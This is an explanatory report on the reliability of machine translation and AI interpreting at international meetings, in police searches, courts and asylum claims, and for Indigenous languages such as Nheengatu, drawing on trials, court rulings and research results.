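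Some of the evidence in favour of AI also comes from a company with an interest in the result. *Enterprise event pros favour AI translation over humans* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey, published by Wordly in June 2026, in which 66% of 205 event organisers at large companies rated AI translation above human interpreters. The survey recorded organisers' opinions and did not check whether any of the interpreting was accurate. Organisers may hear no complaints because their audiences cannot tell when the interpreting is wrong.

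Some of the grading was also indirect, because the team worked from an English translation of the speech when no grader knew both languages. For the Chinese speech in the multilingual sequence, graders judged only whether the output made sense, without looking at the source. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning could therefore have earned full marks, but the five renditions of that speech averaged only 35%.

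The WHO tested one product, but it says another international organisation got very similar results with a competitor, KUDO. Both tests are probably too old to be a good guide to the speech models companies released in 2026. The WHO called its study a baseline for later comparisons, and repeating it with current systems and a human control group would be more useful than arguing over the old scores.

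### Whose name for the islands?

An ordinary translation can still contradict a government's position. Japan controls the uninhabited Senkaku Islands, which China claims and calls Diaoyu. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, had used Google Translate since 2020 to subtitle the live stream of its English-language channel in several languages. On 10 February 2025, NHK found that the subtitles to a report had used the islands' Chinese name. Two days later it announced the end of the service, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK Terminates AI Translation Service After Geopolitical Naming Error*.

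Press reports collected there disagree about whether the subtitles were in English or Chinese. "Diaoyu" would be a strange substitution in English, but it is the usual name in Chinese, so a model trained on ordinary Chinese text would be expected to produce it. The Japanese name can also be written in Chinese, and a human translator at NHK would have known to use it. "Diaoyu" is normal in a Beijing newspaper but looks like a concession when Japan's public broadcaster uses it.

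A similar complaint arose in South Korea in April 2026 over the islets it controls and calls Dokdo, which Japan claims as Takeshima. Asia Business Daily's *Dokdo or Takeshima, Kimchi or Paocai?* reports that Seo Kyungduk, a professor at Sungshin Women's University, objected to Google Translate turning "Dokdo" into "Takeshima" in Japanese. He pointed to a Netflix programme whose Japanese subtitles spelled out the Korean pronunciation instead. "Takeshima" may well be more useful to a tourist, because Japanese people know the islets by that name, but it would reverse the point a Korean minister makes by saying "Dokdo" to a Japanese audience.

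Using a third name does not avoid the dispute, because Seo also objects to Google Maps labeling the islets "Liancourt Rocks" in 42 countries, as Asia Business Daily reports in *Google Labels Dokdo as "Liancourt Rocks" in 42 Countries*. The safest rule for an interpreter is to keep the name the speaker used, so that the Korean minister's "Dokdo" stays "Dokdo" in Japanese and the Japanese minister's "Takeshima" stays "Takeshima" in Korean. A glossary could make a machine follow this rule fairly easily, if the product accepts one. Wordly told the WHO that users could not train its system.

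Governments do rename things in their own statements. Japan's Shimane Prefecture holds an annual "Takeshima Day", named after islands that South Korea calls Dokdo. In its English *Statement by Spokesperson of Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Republic of Korea* (2026), South Korea's foreign ministry protested against the so-called "Dokdo Day". The ministry is entitled to that wording in its own statement, but an interpreter who used it when interpreting for a Japanese official would be changing Japan's position.

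### What international organisations allow

The WHO concluded that Wordly was not fit for meetings with outsiders, and its 2025 guidance on AI had already ruled out such use. Staff may use machine interpreting among themselves. The report recommends that someone who knows the languages attend and that the interpreters check the recordings.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is somewhat more permissive. It tried Wordly and another product, Interprefy, at informal events in 2023 and 2024. Delegates found the output acceptable for general information in most languages, but not in Arabic, according to ITU's *Report on the Challenges and Opportunities of the Use of AI-Powered Interpretation* (2025). ITU did not formally score the output in those trials. It asked suppliers for an objective evaluation of their quality, but none could provide one.

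On 20 January 2026, ITU ran AI captions and interpreting throughout a meeting of its working group on languages and asked the delegates to evaluate them. ITU's *Summary Record of the Seventeenth Meeting* (2026) reports that some delegates had noticed improvements but did not think the quality was good enough for formal meetings or technical terms. The secretariat agreed and said it was limiting tests to informal groups. ITU's *Report on the Outcomes of the 17th Meeting* (2026) repeated the delegates' caution to the agency's governing Council in March. Neither document gives scores, so the improvement cannot be compared with the WHO's 46%. ITU also planned to pilot its own system in mid-2026.

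The UN General Assembly has mostly addressed written text. Its resolution *Multilingualism* (2024) asked for human oversight of machine-translated online content and mentioned the reputational risk of leaving it unedited. A new resolution in September 2026 encouraged the Secretary-General to use machine translation and AI drafting tools under appropriate human oversight, according to the Andorran delegate who introduced it. The UN's language department and its partner universities went further in the United Nations' *Report of the Eighth MoU Conference* (2025), stating that only humans have the judgement that intergovernmental settings require. These institutions train and employ linguists, and the report gives no test results to support the claim.

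In November 2026, UN spokesperson Stéphane Dujarric said the organisation used AI in translation "always with a human in the loop". Abdellaoui replies that this means little if the human has no time to check the output or cannot reject it without consequences. She also says managers have raised productivity standards, partly because they expect the technology to save time.

The UN publishes automatic transcripts of meetings and rightly includes a notice that they are not official records. In *General Assembly*, the UN's transcript of the September meeting, the Andorran delegate seems to cite one resolution under two numbers, 79/232 and then 79/237. The text alone does not show whether the delegate, an interpreter or the software made the slip.

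EU institutions have concentrated on tools that assist their linguists. The European Commission's *International cooperation in language services* (2026) describes a language model for all 24 official languages and the use of AI in translation workflows, but does not mention replacing interpreters. The Brussels Times reports that a researcher tested an AI aid for human interpreters in real meetings with the Commission's interpreting service, hoping it would help newcomers catch up with experienced colleagues. The European Parliament has moved closer to machine interpreting with a contract for live transcription and translation of speech in 24 languages. Its language experts judged the bids, and linguistic quality decided the winner, according to Slator's *European Parliament Speech Translation Contract*.

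Foreign ministries seem to disclose much less. Their public statements show how carefully they choose names but include little about whether their delegations use machines to interpret in talks.

A rule that requires a human interpreter may not keep machine output out of a meeting either. *AI and Fraud in the Booth* (rpstranslations, 2026), from an interpreter's blog, describes two events where people hired as conference interpreters read machine translations aloud from their screens. Colleagues in other booths noticed long delays and repeated mistakes with names. These accounts are second-hand and come from a member of the profession, but the deception requires only a laptop, and with faster software the delay would no longer reveal it.

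### Meetings that would otherwise have no interpreter

Many meetings have no human interpreters for AI to replace. ITU funds interpreting only for a fixed list of meetings. Secretary-General António Guterres warned in January 2026 of the UN's imminent financial collapse, and the UN has since cut sign-language interpreting and live captioning and limited spoken interpreting, according to Slator's *United Nations Lacks Funds to Ensure Language Accessibility*. ITU put the cost of testing AI interpreting at about 150 to 300 US dollars an hour for all language combinations together.

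A delegate who speaks only Spanish cannot follow a workshop held in English, but even a rough rendition would tell her the topic and when she might want to ask a question. ITU therefore sees a use for machine interpreting at lectures with little discussion, regional meetings called at short notice and round tables where several groups talk at once. It excludes negotiations and sensitive or highly technical subjects. According to ITU's *Implementation of Resolution 154 (Rev. Bucharest, 2022) and Resolution 1372* (2025), a wider UN initiative aims to introduce AI interpreting in at least 10% of meetings, if member states approve, or at meetings that would otherwise have no interpreting.

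The argument works for lectures, but it is weaker when a delegate relies on the details. Without interpreting, she at least knows that she has missed something, whereas a fluent rendition that is half wrong may lead her to report to her capital that Spain has accused the United States of terrorism. The word "informal" is also a poor guide to the risk, because delegations often settle the wording of a text in informal consultations and create ambiguities there that a machine could resolve by accident. The WHO's staff-only limit is safer for any meeting at which states explain their positions.

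Organisers can sometimes avoid having to choose between machine interpreting and no interpreting. Since October 2025, ITU has been recruiting local interpreters to work remotely over Zoom on a trial basis, which saves travel costs. It has also asked member states to nominate more local interpreters.

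## What has gone wrong in courts, police encounters and asylum claims?

Most of the documented errors in justice systems happened at traffic stops, at clerks' windows and in written asylum applications, rather than in courtrooms. The best evidence comes from American traffic stops, because a driver charged with carrying drugs usually has a lawyer, who has a strong reason to examine how the officer got permission to search.

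### "Can I find the car?"

At about three in the morning on 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper, Ryan Wolting, stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora for driving a car with a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on the laptop in his patrol car, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen and answered aloud. Wolting eventually asked to search the car. He testified that Cruz-Zamora said "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal his money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

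American police may search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but the prosecution must prove that the driver understood the request and agreed freely. In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that the prosecution had not proved this and excluded the drugs as evidence. The officer, Wolting, recalled typing "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car" into Google Translate. It translated the first as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Translating the Spanish back into English with the same software, a check known as back-translation, gave "Can I find the car". That second translation could also have been wrong, but a professional interpreter testified that a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car that way.

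The patrol car's camera recorded what Cruz-Zamora said but not what was on the laptop, so nobody could establish which question he had agreed to. Another interpreter counted nine times when he said he did not understand. On one of these, just before the supposed consent, Wolting asked in English whether he understood, and Cruz-Zamora said no. Wolting then typed something, and Cruz-Zamora replied, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes."

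The prosecution also argued that the evidence should be admitted even if the search was unlawful. Courts sometimes allow this when an officer has reasonably relied on someone else's mistake, and the prosecution said that Wolting had relied on Google's. It added that an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot tell whether a translation is accurate, whether it comes from software or a live interpreter. That is true, but a live interpreter could have told Wolting that the driver was confused, and could have testified later about what each man said. The judge accepted that an officer might use the app to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to a search, especially as Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable.

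### Which Spanish word means "search"?

A federal court in Texas had reached the opposite result a year earlier, in *United States v. Salas Antuna*. An officer had looked up the Spanish on Google Translate and asked "Puedo buscar?" while pointing to his eyes and then to the vehicle. The Texas court acknowledged that the phrase was imprecise but held that the officer had reasonably relied on it. The Kansas court considered the case different because the Texas officer had also asked in English and the driver had responded by opening the boot.

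In October 2021 a federal judge in Pennsylvania considered a different verb in *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza*. The app had used "registrar", and the prosecution lost the point because it offered no evidence that this means "to search", according to Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent*. "Registrar" is a standard Spanish verb for a police search, although it can also mean "to register", so the app may have used a better word than it did in Kansas.

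The judge also had doubts because some of the app's output made no sense, according to the legal blog post *M.D.Pa.: Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports that he called the app useful but found it had "an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error". He still ruled against the driver and admitted the large package of fentanyl the officer had found, under a rule that lets police search a car without consent if they have good reason to expect evidence of a crime inside.

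The same verb probably came up again in July 2025, when Judge Griffin, writing for a federal appeals court, upheld a car search in *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025). A Kentucky trooper, Ethan Whitlock, had typed questions into Google Translate and shown the Spanish to Ceja-Torres, who answered in English. When Whitlock asked to search the car, Ceja-Torres nodded. Whitlock found drugs, and Ceja-Torres later received a nine-year sentence. His appeal included screenshots in which Google Translate turned "search" into a Spanish word for "register". If that word was "registrar", which can also mean "search", the screenshots may not show a mistake. The court treated the problem as hypothetical because there was no evidence of a mistranslation at the stop. It also reasoned that a driver who thought the trooper wanted to register his car would have looked confused.

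The opinion mentions no saved copy of the Spanish questions. In Kansas the missing record counted against the prosecution, and in Kentucky the lack of proof counted against the driver. The two results are compatible, since Cruz-Zamora kept saying he did not understand, Ceja-Torres showed no confusion, and appeal judges defer to the trial court on such facts. But the Kentucky reasoning works only for translations bad enough to cause visible confusion. Whitlock testified that when Spanish speakers misunderstood the app, their confusion was obvious, but he could not have known about anyone who misunderstood a question and gave an answer that happened to fit. For example, a driver could nod whether he understood the question as "May I search the car?" or "May I look at the car?"

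### A phone passed back and forth

The officers in the Kansas and Kentucky stops typed, but in Pennsylvania in December 2018, Trooper Jeremy Hoy and Vismani Canales Carmenates took turns speaking into Google Translate on Hoy's phone. If either man paused mid-sentence, the app stopped recording and began to translate, so a hesitant speaker could lose the end of his answer. The app left many of Carmenates's long replies untranslated and reduced others to fragments such as "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat".

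Hoy then used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said yes and took out a suitcase, but Hoy pointed to a duffel bag and gestured for him to open it. The bags held about 39 pounds of marijuana. Carmenates testified that he thought Hoy only wanted to see the luggage, and that he did not think he could refuse once Hoy began pointing.

The trial court excluded the marijuana. A panel of Pennsylvania's Superior Court reversed that decision in September 2020, but the court withdrew the panel's ruling and reheard the case before nine judges. Judge Dubow's final opinion, *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates* (2021), upheld the exclusion. The language barrier was only part of the case. Carmenates had also been standing in the cold without a jacket, Hoy had not returned his licence, and nobody had told him he could say no.

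Hoy also chose the most important word, "see", himself. A faithful human interpreter would have had to keep it, and Carmenates could have misunderstood it in the same way. Hoy had a Spanish consent form in his car that would have stated the request precisely, but he did not use it. The ruling is therefore better evidence against improvised questions than against machine translation, although the garbled answers should have warned Hoy that the app was failing.

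Police can also do worse without a translation app. Google Translate would probably have served Jeffrey Arce better than an officer's English did in Ohio in 2023. Arce repeatedly held out his phone so that the person on the line could interpret, but the officer refused each time. She then said in English, "You're good if we look?", and he asked her to repeat it. When she said it again as a statement, he shrugged and answered, "No problem." Judge Osowik (2025), in *State v. Arce*, upheld a ruling that this was not valid consent, partly because the officer got an interpreter minutes later to explain his rights. Another judge agreed with the result but called it a close case.

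### At the clerk's window in California

California's courts used machine translation on a much larger scale. Around 2020 the state's Judicial Council launched an app that transcribed speech and translated the text, for use at counters, clerks' windows and self-help centres. At least 32 county courts used it before it was discontinued in April 2026, according to Language Access Advocates' *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from organisations that help people who speak little English. The organisations requested records from the Judicial Council and 13 county courts, and asked qualified translators to retranslate some exchanges.

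The records include both the transcript and the translation, so it is possible to see where some of the errors began. One man needed proof that he had dealt with a conviction for driving under the influence (DUI). He seems to have said the English letters in the middle of a Spanish sentence. The speech recogniser transcribed them as "DIU hay", which sounds almost the same when read aloud in Spanish, but "DIU" is the Spanish abbreviation for an intrauterine device. The app then correctly translated "DIU" as "IUD". The clerk asked which paperwork he meant, and he explained again that he needed it to show that he was in the country legally. The app translated his mention of immigration papers as just "paperwork", and the clerk eventually told him that the court had no case for him.

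Another person typed "diguay", a phonetic spelling of "DUI", and the app left it untranslated. The clerk did not realise that a DUI was why the person had no licence, and offered more time to produce a licence.

The last column of the table is a judgement about someone who sees only the translation.

| What the speaker meant | What the app produced | Would the reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| "I have a DUI" | "I have an IUD" | Yes, at a traffic counter |
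| A plea of "no contest" | "No competition", in Spanish | Probably, but not what it should have said |
| Fear that a third person might hurt the speaker | "I'll be scared If you do something to me" | Perhaps, if the clerk knows the context |
| "I do not have so much money", in Punjabi | "I have so much money" | No |
| A request for the name, phone number and address of the person getting a restraining order | A request for the name of the person who "receives the phone number", in Arabic | Probably, as a muddle |

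The Punjabi error is the most worrying because it reverses the meaning of an ordinary sentence, and a clerk deciding what help to offer would have no reason to question it. The error in the third row, like the one in "me tocó el brazo", comes from a missing subject. The Spanish "si me hace algo" can mean "if he", "if she" or "if you do something to me". The app translated it with "you", which made someone seeking protection from another person appear to be afraid of the clerk.

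The app's mistakes also affected court staff. When a clerk apparently tried to explain a form for asking a judge to reduce a fine, the app transcribed the words as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever." It then translated that accurately into Spanish for someone who faced a $700 fine and had said they could not pay. In another exchange, the app produced only strings such as "Honda navi", perhaps because it had identified the wrong language. The clerk replied, "Because you don't make sense," and then, "We're done."

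The Judicial Council had meant the app as a last resort for short, simple exchanges. The National Center for State Courts reported in a June 2025 presentation that staff had reviewed some Spanish conversations but none in other languages, including Punjabi. The survey behind the presentation concluded that the app should not handle complicated questions and found that some members of the public resisted it or found it confusing.

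Language Access Advocates selected these examples to support a demand for human review, and they do not say how many exchanges they examined. But the documents are good evidence that these particular errors happened, since they show the words on both sides of the screen. The letter also describes judges who pressed tenants to go ahead without an interpreter and courts that told people to bring a friend, so some users would have had no language help without the app.

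### A greeting beside a bulldozer

The evidence for the best-known arrest is much thinner. In October 2017, a Palestinian builder in the West Bank posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer at work, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours, according to *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026). They released him once they discovered the mistake, and Facebook apologised. This account is a professional interpreter's retelling nine years later, and it relies on press reports from the time for the detail that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest.

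The photograph should have suggested a man at work, but because attackers had used bulldozers before, it made the mistranslation more convincing. The original caption was still there, unlike the questions on Wolting's laptop, and an Arabic speaker could have corrected the translation in seconds. The police apparently did not check it until the man was in custody.

American immigration officials have also used Google Translate to read what refugees write online when vetting them, as ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can’t Replace Human Translators* reported some years ago. To show the risk, ProPublica tested a Persian joke about Iranian officials whose relatives live in the West. The text asked, "Whose child lives in America?" Google translated it as "When will you taste America?", which an anxious official could take as a threat. No refugee's case depended on this test, but jokes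 and slogans are a large part of what people post.

### "We" for "I", and a boss for a father

Almost all the asylum cases come from one organisation, Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators who work with migrants. Its piece *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* describes two applications that failed after a machine had changed a word. In one, every "I" in an Afghan woman's written statement became "we". In the other, a survivor of domestic violence described abuse by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also a colloquial way to say "my father", and the machine translated this as "my boss". The group says both women won after its translators stepped in.

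Both mistranslations read fluently, and both change what the claim is about. A woman beaten by her father is describing violence at home, from which her family may not protect her. If the translation says "my boss" instead, her account may look like a labour dispute or a criminal complaint. An official who read that translation would have had no reason to look for a second meaning.

Respond Crisis Translation does not name the software, publish the documents or say whether an official or someone helping the applicant ran the translation. It also does not give the authorities' reasons for refusing the claims, so the altered words may have been one weakness among several. The group provides human translation and asks readers for donations, which gives it an interest in such stories. But it had also translated more than 13,000 asylum applications, according to The Star's 2023 report *AI’s ‘insane’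 translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, which describes other errors, including names that became months of the year and events placed in the wrong time frame. The name error could arise in Spanish, where "vino Julio" can mean that a man called Julio came or that July did.

### How one pronoun becomes a contradiction

A wrong pronoun matters more in an asylum claim than in most documents because the applicant often has no witnesses or papers, and the official must decide largely by whether the story stays the same. The applicant may tell it at the border, in a written statement, in a long interview and before a judge, often over several years and through different interpreters or software. The official usually sees only the English versions.

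Suppose the English version of the Afghan woman's statement says "we were at home when they came", and she tells the interviewer that she was alone. The two accounts agree in her own language but conflict in English, so the official will want to know who else was in the house and why they have not given evidence. If she answers that nobody else was there, she contradicts her signed statement, and if she says that she never wrote "we", she sounds as if she is inventing an excuse. The official cannot tell from the English whether she lied, misremembered or was mistranslated through no fault of her own.

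American law allows small discrepancies to count. Since the REAL ID Act of 2005, an immigration judge may find an applicant not credible because of an inconsistency that does not go to the heart of the claim, although the judge must consider all the circumstances. Respond Crisis Translation's founder, Ariel Koren, complains that the government uses "small language technicalities" to justify deportations and that an application therefore has to be perfect. Perfection is unlikely, even with good software, because an applicant's accounts contain so many details:

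chance of at least one altered detail = 1 − (1 − error rate)^number of details

A machine that interprets 99.5% of details correctly could still be more likely than not to alter something in a file. If a file contains four accounts, each with 50 dates, names and actions, it has 200 details. With an error rate of one in 200, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that errors are independent.

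A machine translation system can repeat the same error, which can make the error harder to notice. If it translates "mi jefe" as "my boss" in every account when the applicant means "my father", the file is consistent but wrong. The contradiction appears only when a human interpreter at the hearing says "my father", and the correct translation then looks like a change in the applicant's story. A better interpreter may therefore hurt the applicant's case at first.

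Translation errors in one document could also lead a judge to disregard others that are correct. In an asylum appeal before the UK's Upper Tribunal in 2026, one ground was that the first judge had given no weight to any of the supporting documents because of limited translation errors in some of them. Nothing suggests that a machine made those errors.

Officials have reason to compare an applicant's accounts, since they often have little other evidence and some applicants do invent their stories. Translation can also help a weak claim by hiding real inconsistencies. But consistency is evidence about the applicant only if the translations are reliable enough that a difference in the English reflects a difference in what she said.

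### Which errors become cases?

None of these cases gives an error rate. If Wolting had found nothing in the car, no court would have asked what he typed. There is no ruling when a driver misunderstands a question, submits to a search that finds nothing and drives on, or when a driver understands the app perfectly. In California, someone could have translators score a random sample of the stored exchanges, in Punjabi and Arabic as well as Spanish. Courts would learn more from that than from another collection of striking examples.

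The known cases probably also give a misleading picture of the errors, because plausible mistakes are harder to notice than obvious ones. Nonsense about a bear and a coat is easy to notice on a recording, but "I have so much money" came to light only because outside translators compared it with the Punjabi. The 200 mistakes by a human interpreter in the Australian trial also came to light after the accused hired a second interpreter. An asylum applicant with no lawyer may never see the English version of her statement, let alone pay someone to check it.

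Most of the software is also old. The Kansas and Pennsylvania stops date from 2017 and 2018, and the California exchanges with known dates are from 2021 to 2023. None of the cases clearly involves a large language model. Language Access Advocates point out that Google began building its Gemini models into Google Translate in December 2025, so an officer using the app today has quite different software from Wolting's. It would probably translate "Can I search the car?" better and produce less gibberish. But any remaining errors would be harder to notice without the signs that alerted people in several of these cases, and an officer who can't read Spanish still couldn't check the translation.

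### Ireland considers the cost

Courts keep considering AI interpreting because human interpreters cost money. In July 2026 the Irish Courts Service was considering AI translators to save some of the roughly €4 million a year it spends on translation and interpreting, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*. The court interpreters they would replace can earn as little as €11 for the day after a postponement at short notice, according to The Irish Times' *Translators complain of ‘ridiculous’ pay and conditions while providing services to State* (2026). Such low pay may drive good interpreters away, which would make AI look better by comparison.

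The same service has had more success with a simpler task. It tested a €170,000 system that transcribes hearings, using recordings from courthouses around the country because it feared the software would mistranscribe strong accents and local expressions. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports 585 errors in more than 30,000 words that staff checked by hand. The service gives the error rate as 2.2%, although those figures work out to slightly under 2%. Poor audio caused far more problems than accents did. Judges and staff now use the system in a small live pilot to find passages in hours of recordings.

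The service tells users not to rely on a transcript until they have checked it against the audio. An Irish judge can do that because the judge understands the English on the recording. If the witness had spoken Lithuanian, the judge would need an interpreter to use the recording, however complete it was.

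## How well do models translate Indigenous languages?

A court can choose among systems trained on a great deal of Lithuanian text, but developers have far less text for most Indigenous languages. *BYOL*, a Microsoft study by Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), estimates that fewer than 100 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough text online to matter much in training a large model. Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, falls into the study's lowest category, for languages with at most five million words (about fifty long novels) in a large, cleaned collection of web text.

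### Few texts, several spellings

A translation model learns mainly from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. In *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing*, Dhawan, Grant and colleagues (2026) started with 154,008 training pairs for Quechua, 26,032 for Guarani and 6,531 for Aymara, an Andean language with about 1.7 million speakers.

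The type of training text matters too. Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* that scripture is the only large digital text in most of the world's languages. A model trained on the Bible learns from many sentences about kings and sacrifices, but few about search warrants or bus stations.

Their own October study covers Nheengatu, a language of the Brazilian Amazon with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. Its writers follow at least four spelling traditions. About 14% of the distinct words in the training data have two or more written forms, and these words make up 70% of the text, compared with 32% for Portuguese. Even the official Nheengatu translation of Brazil's constitution has both "istadu-ita" (states), 63 times, and "istadu-itá", 23 times. A model therefore has fewer examples of each form to learn from, and whichever spelling it produces will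 look wrong to some readers.

Dialects can differ far more than spellings do. Nahuatl is a group of more than 30 varieties spoken in Mexico and Central America. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks on Machine Translation* (de Gibert, Pugh and colleagues, 2025) describes Nahuatl training data that mixes several varieties and includes colonial-era texts, while the test data uses the variety of the Huasteca region. A product that lists "Nahuatl" may work for one witness and fail for another who lives nearby but speaks a different variety.

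### Long words and missing distinctions

Many Indigenous languages of the Americas build long words from many parts. In some dialects of Inuktitut, "I am from Ottawa" is the single word "Ottawamiuvunga", which combines the city's name, a part for the inhabitants of a place and an ending for "I am". The same long word rarely appears in training data often enough for a model to learn it whole, so the model has to work with pieces. Software usually chooses these pieces by frequency, and they may not match the parts that carry meaning. Dhawan and colleagues suspect this mismatch is why their Aymara results stayed poor even after they cleaned up the spelling.

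Word order also makes live interpreting harder. Suzie Napayok-Short, who interprets for the legislature of Canada's Northwest Territories, explains in Cabin Radio's *How Google Translate learned Inuktut* that the speaker comes last in an Inuktitut sentence. "I'm going to the store" becomes roughly "the store is the location to which go I now". The English sentence starts with "I", so a simultaneous system must either wait for the end of the Inuktitut sentence or guess who is going.

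Some languages also require speakers to make distinctions that are optional in English and Spanish. One example is the Cuzco Quechua hearsay ending mentioned earlier. Quechua also has two words for "we", one that includes the listener and one that doesn't. If a judge says in English, "We will meet again on Monday," the Quechua translation has to show whether "we" includes the defendant. A human interpreter can ask the judge, but a model will pick a word, and if it's the wrong one, the defendant may miss his hearing.

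Legal terms often have no settled equivalent in Indigenous languages. A community that has never held trials in its language may have several competing terms for "civil registry", or none, and a model trained on its texts will reproduce that uncertainty.

### Brazil's constitution as a test

Nheengatu has an unusual advantage because Brazil's federal constitution has been translated into it. Fifteen Indigenous translators worked on the text for two years, and Brazil's Supreme Court and National Council of Justice published it in 2023. Carraro and colleagues matched the Nheengatu and Portuguese versions by article, paragraph and item number. They added dictionary examples, school books and transcribed conversations, which gave them about 14,500 pairs of matching text. Only 23 of the training pairs are religious.

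They used this material to adapt NLLB-200, Meta's open translation model for 200 languages, which does not cover Nheengatu. For the legal test, they held back whole articles of the constitution so the model had to translate provisions it had not been trained on.

The table gives their two final systems' scores on chrF++, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short character strings, words and word pairs a translation shares with a human reference translation. The last column shows the score for copying the Portuguese untranslated.

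| Test material | Portuguese to Nheengatu | Nheengatu to Portuguese | Copying the Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen articles of the constitution | 31.7–32.8 | 37.4–38.1 | 13.8 |
| Transcribed conversation | 45.2–47.5 | 49.4–49.7 | 9.3 |
| Mostly short dictionary examples | 64.1–64.5 | 57.1–58.8 | 12.2 |

The same systems score twice as high on dictionary examples as on the constitution, so a single score for Nheengatu would mean little. Using a model about twice the size did not improve translation of legal text into Nheengatu, and neither did longer training.

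A low score does not always indicate a bad translation. One output scored 42 although it differed from the reference mainly in its accents and nasal marks. The researchers inspected 20 legal passages, and in at least three the model's translation was closer to the Portuguese than the official one was. For example, the model wrote "sixty" where the printed Nheengatu constitution has "65". No speakers have yet rated the output, so nobody knows how many of the translated provisions would mislead a reader.

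### How many legal terms come out right?

Carraro and colleagues also counted how often the model translated legal and other listed Portuguese terms with an expected Nheengatu word. On the articles used for development, the basic model did so for 51.5% of 198 terms. They then trained the model on a glossary and inserted the Nheengatu term next to the Portuguese one in the text to be translated. With these hints, the share rose to 66.2%. On the final test articles, hints raised it from 47.8% to 57.3%, so more than four in ten terms still did not match.

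The count somewhat overstates the errors, because it treats some correctly inflected or respelled terms as misses. But the misses also included "death certificate" and the word "cruel" in the constitution's ban on cruel punishments, which would read as a ban on punishment if that word were left out.

More text of the same kind might not solve the problem. Half of the missed terms appeared at least ten times in training, but the written sources often used different Nheengatu words for the same concept. The largest modern dictionary had a usable equivalent for only one of 54 unresolved legal terms. Somebody has to choose the terms, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no authority to do so. They compiled the glossary themselves and had received no reply from the Nheengatu Language Academy. A higher percentage therefore means that the model followed their glossary more often, which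 is useful only if speakers accept the glossary.

### Output that repeats itself

A stricter method forces the model to include the glossary terms. Its best version raised the share of matching terms to 83.3% on the development articles, but 8.2% of its outputs got stuck repeating themselves, compared with 1.7% for ordinary translation. Some were many times the length of the reference translation, and some included lists that are not in the constitution.

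The standard score barely registers this, because chrF++ gives more weight to missing material than to surplus. In simplified form:

score = 100 × 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

P is the share of the output that matches the reference, and R is the share of the reference that appears in the output. If a model produces a perfect translation three times in a row, R is 1 and P is one third, so the score is still about 71. Across the whole development set, the repetition lowered the score by only 0.59 points.

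The researchers mostly fixed the problem by detecting loops and translating those sentences again without forced terms. This cut the share of repetitive outputs to 0.9% but also lowered the share of matching terms to 77.3%. Readers would notice an endless loop, but they might mistake an invented item in a list of rights for actual law.

### Conversation is a different test

Before the researchers added conversation to the training data, their model scored about 23 on it in both directions. Adding 3,408 pairs, about a third of them from conversation, roughly doubled that score and left the results on written text almost unchanged. The other added pairs may also have contributed to the gain. A test on written text alone would have missed the model's weakness in conversation, and witness testimony is much closer to the recorded conversations than to a text like a constitution.

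The remaining errors would matter in a statement. The model translated "asu", which meant "I went", as the Portuguese for "I go". It turned "Dada", a person's name, into "Dad", much as another system turned an asylum applicant's father into her boss. Some versions of the model inserted "disque", a Portuguese word meaning roughly "they say", where the Nheengatu had no such marker, which would make an eyewitness seem to be repeating a rumour.

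### Speakers and scores disagree

IBM researchers in Brazil had reported better scores for Nheengatu. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez, 2025) gives averages of 69.1 into Nheengatu and 66.9 into Portuguese on a closely related measure. The standard deviations were about 34 points, so some sentences must have come out nearly perfect and others very badly. Carraro and colleagues explain that the test sentences were a random sample of the same short dictionary sentences used in training. For Guarani Mbya, another Brazilian language, the IBM team tested on separate sources, and the average into Portuguese was only 40.2.

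In *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024), Pinhanez and colleagues at IBM had evaluators rate the usefulness of 300 outputs from a Guarani Mbya translator and compared the ratings with automatic scores. They did the same for Nheengatu. According to Carraro and colleagues, the group found that speakers' judgements differed substantially from the automatic scores.

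De Gibert and colleagues compared chrF++, an automatic score, with bilingual speakers' ratings of 200 test sentences translated from Spanish into each of three languages. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.63 for Guarani, 0.55 for Nahuatl and 0.38 for Bribri, a language of Costa Rica. A measure like that can help researchers choose between two systems, but it isn't reliable enough for a judge to use in deciding whether to trust a particular sentence.

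### Translators try Google and Microsoft

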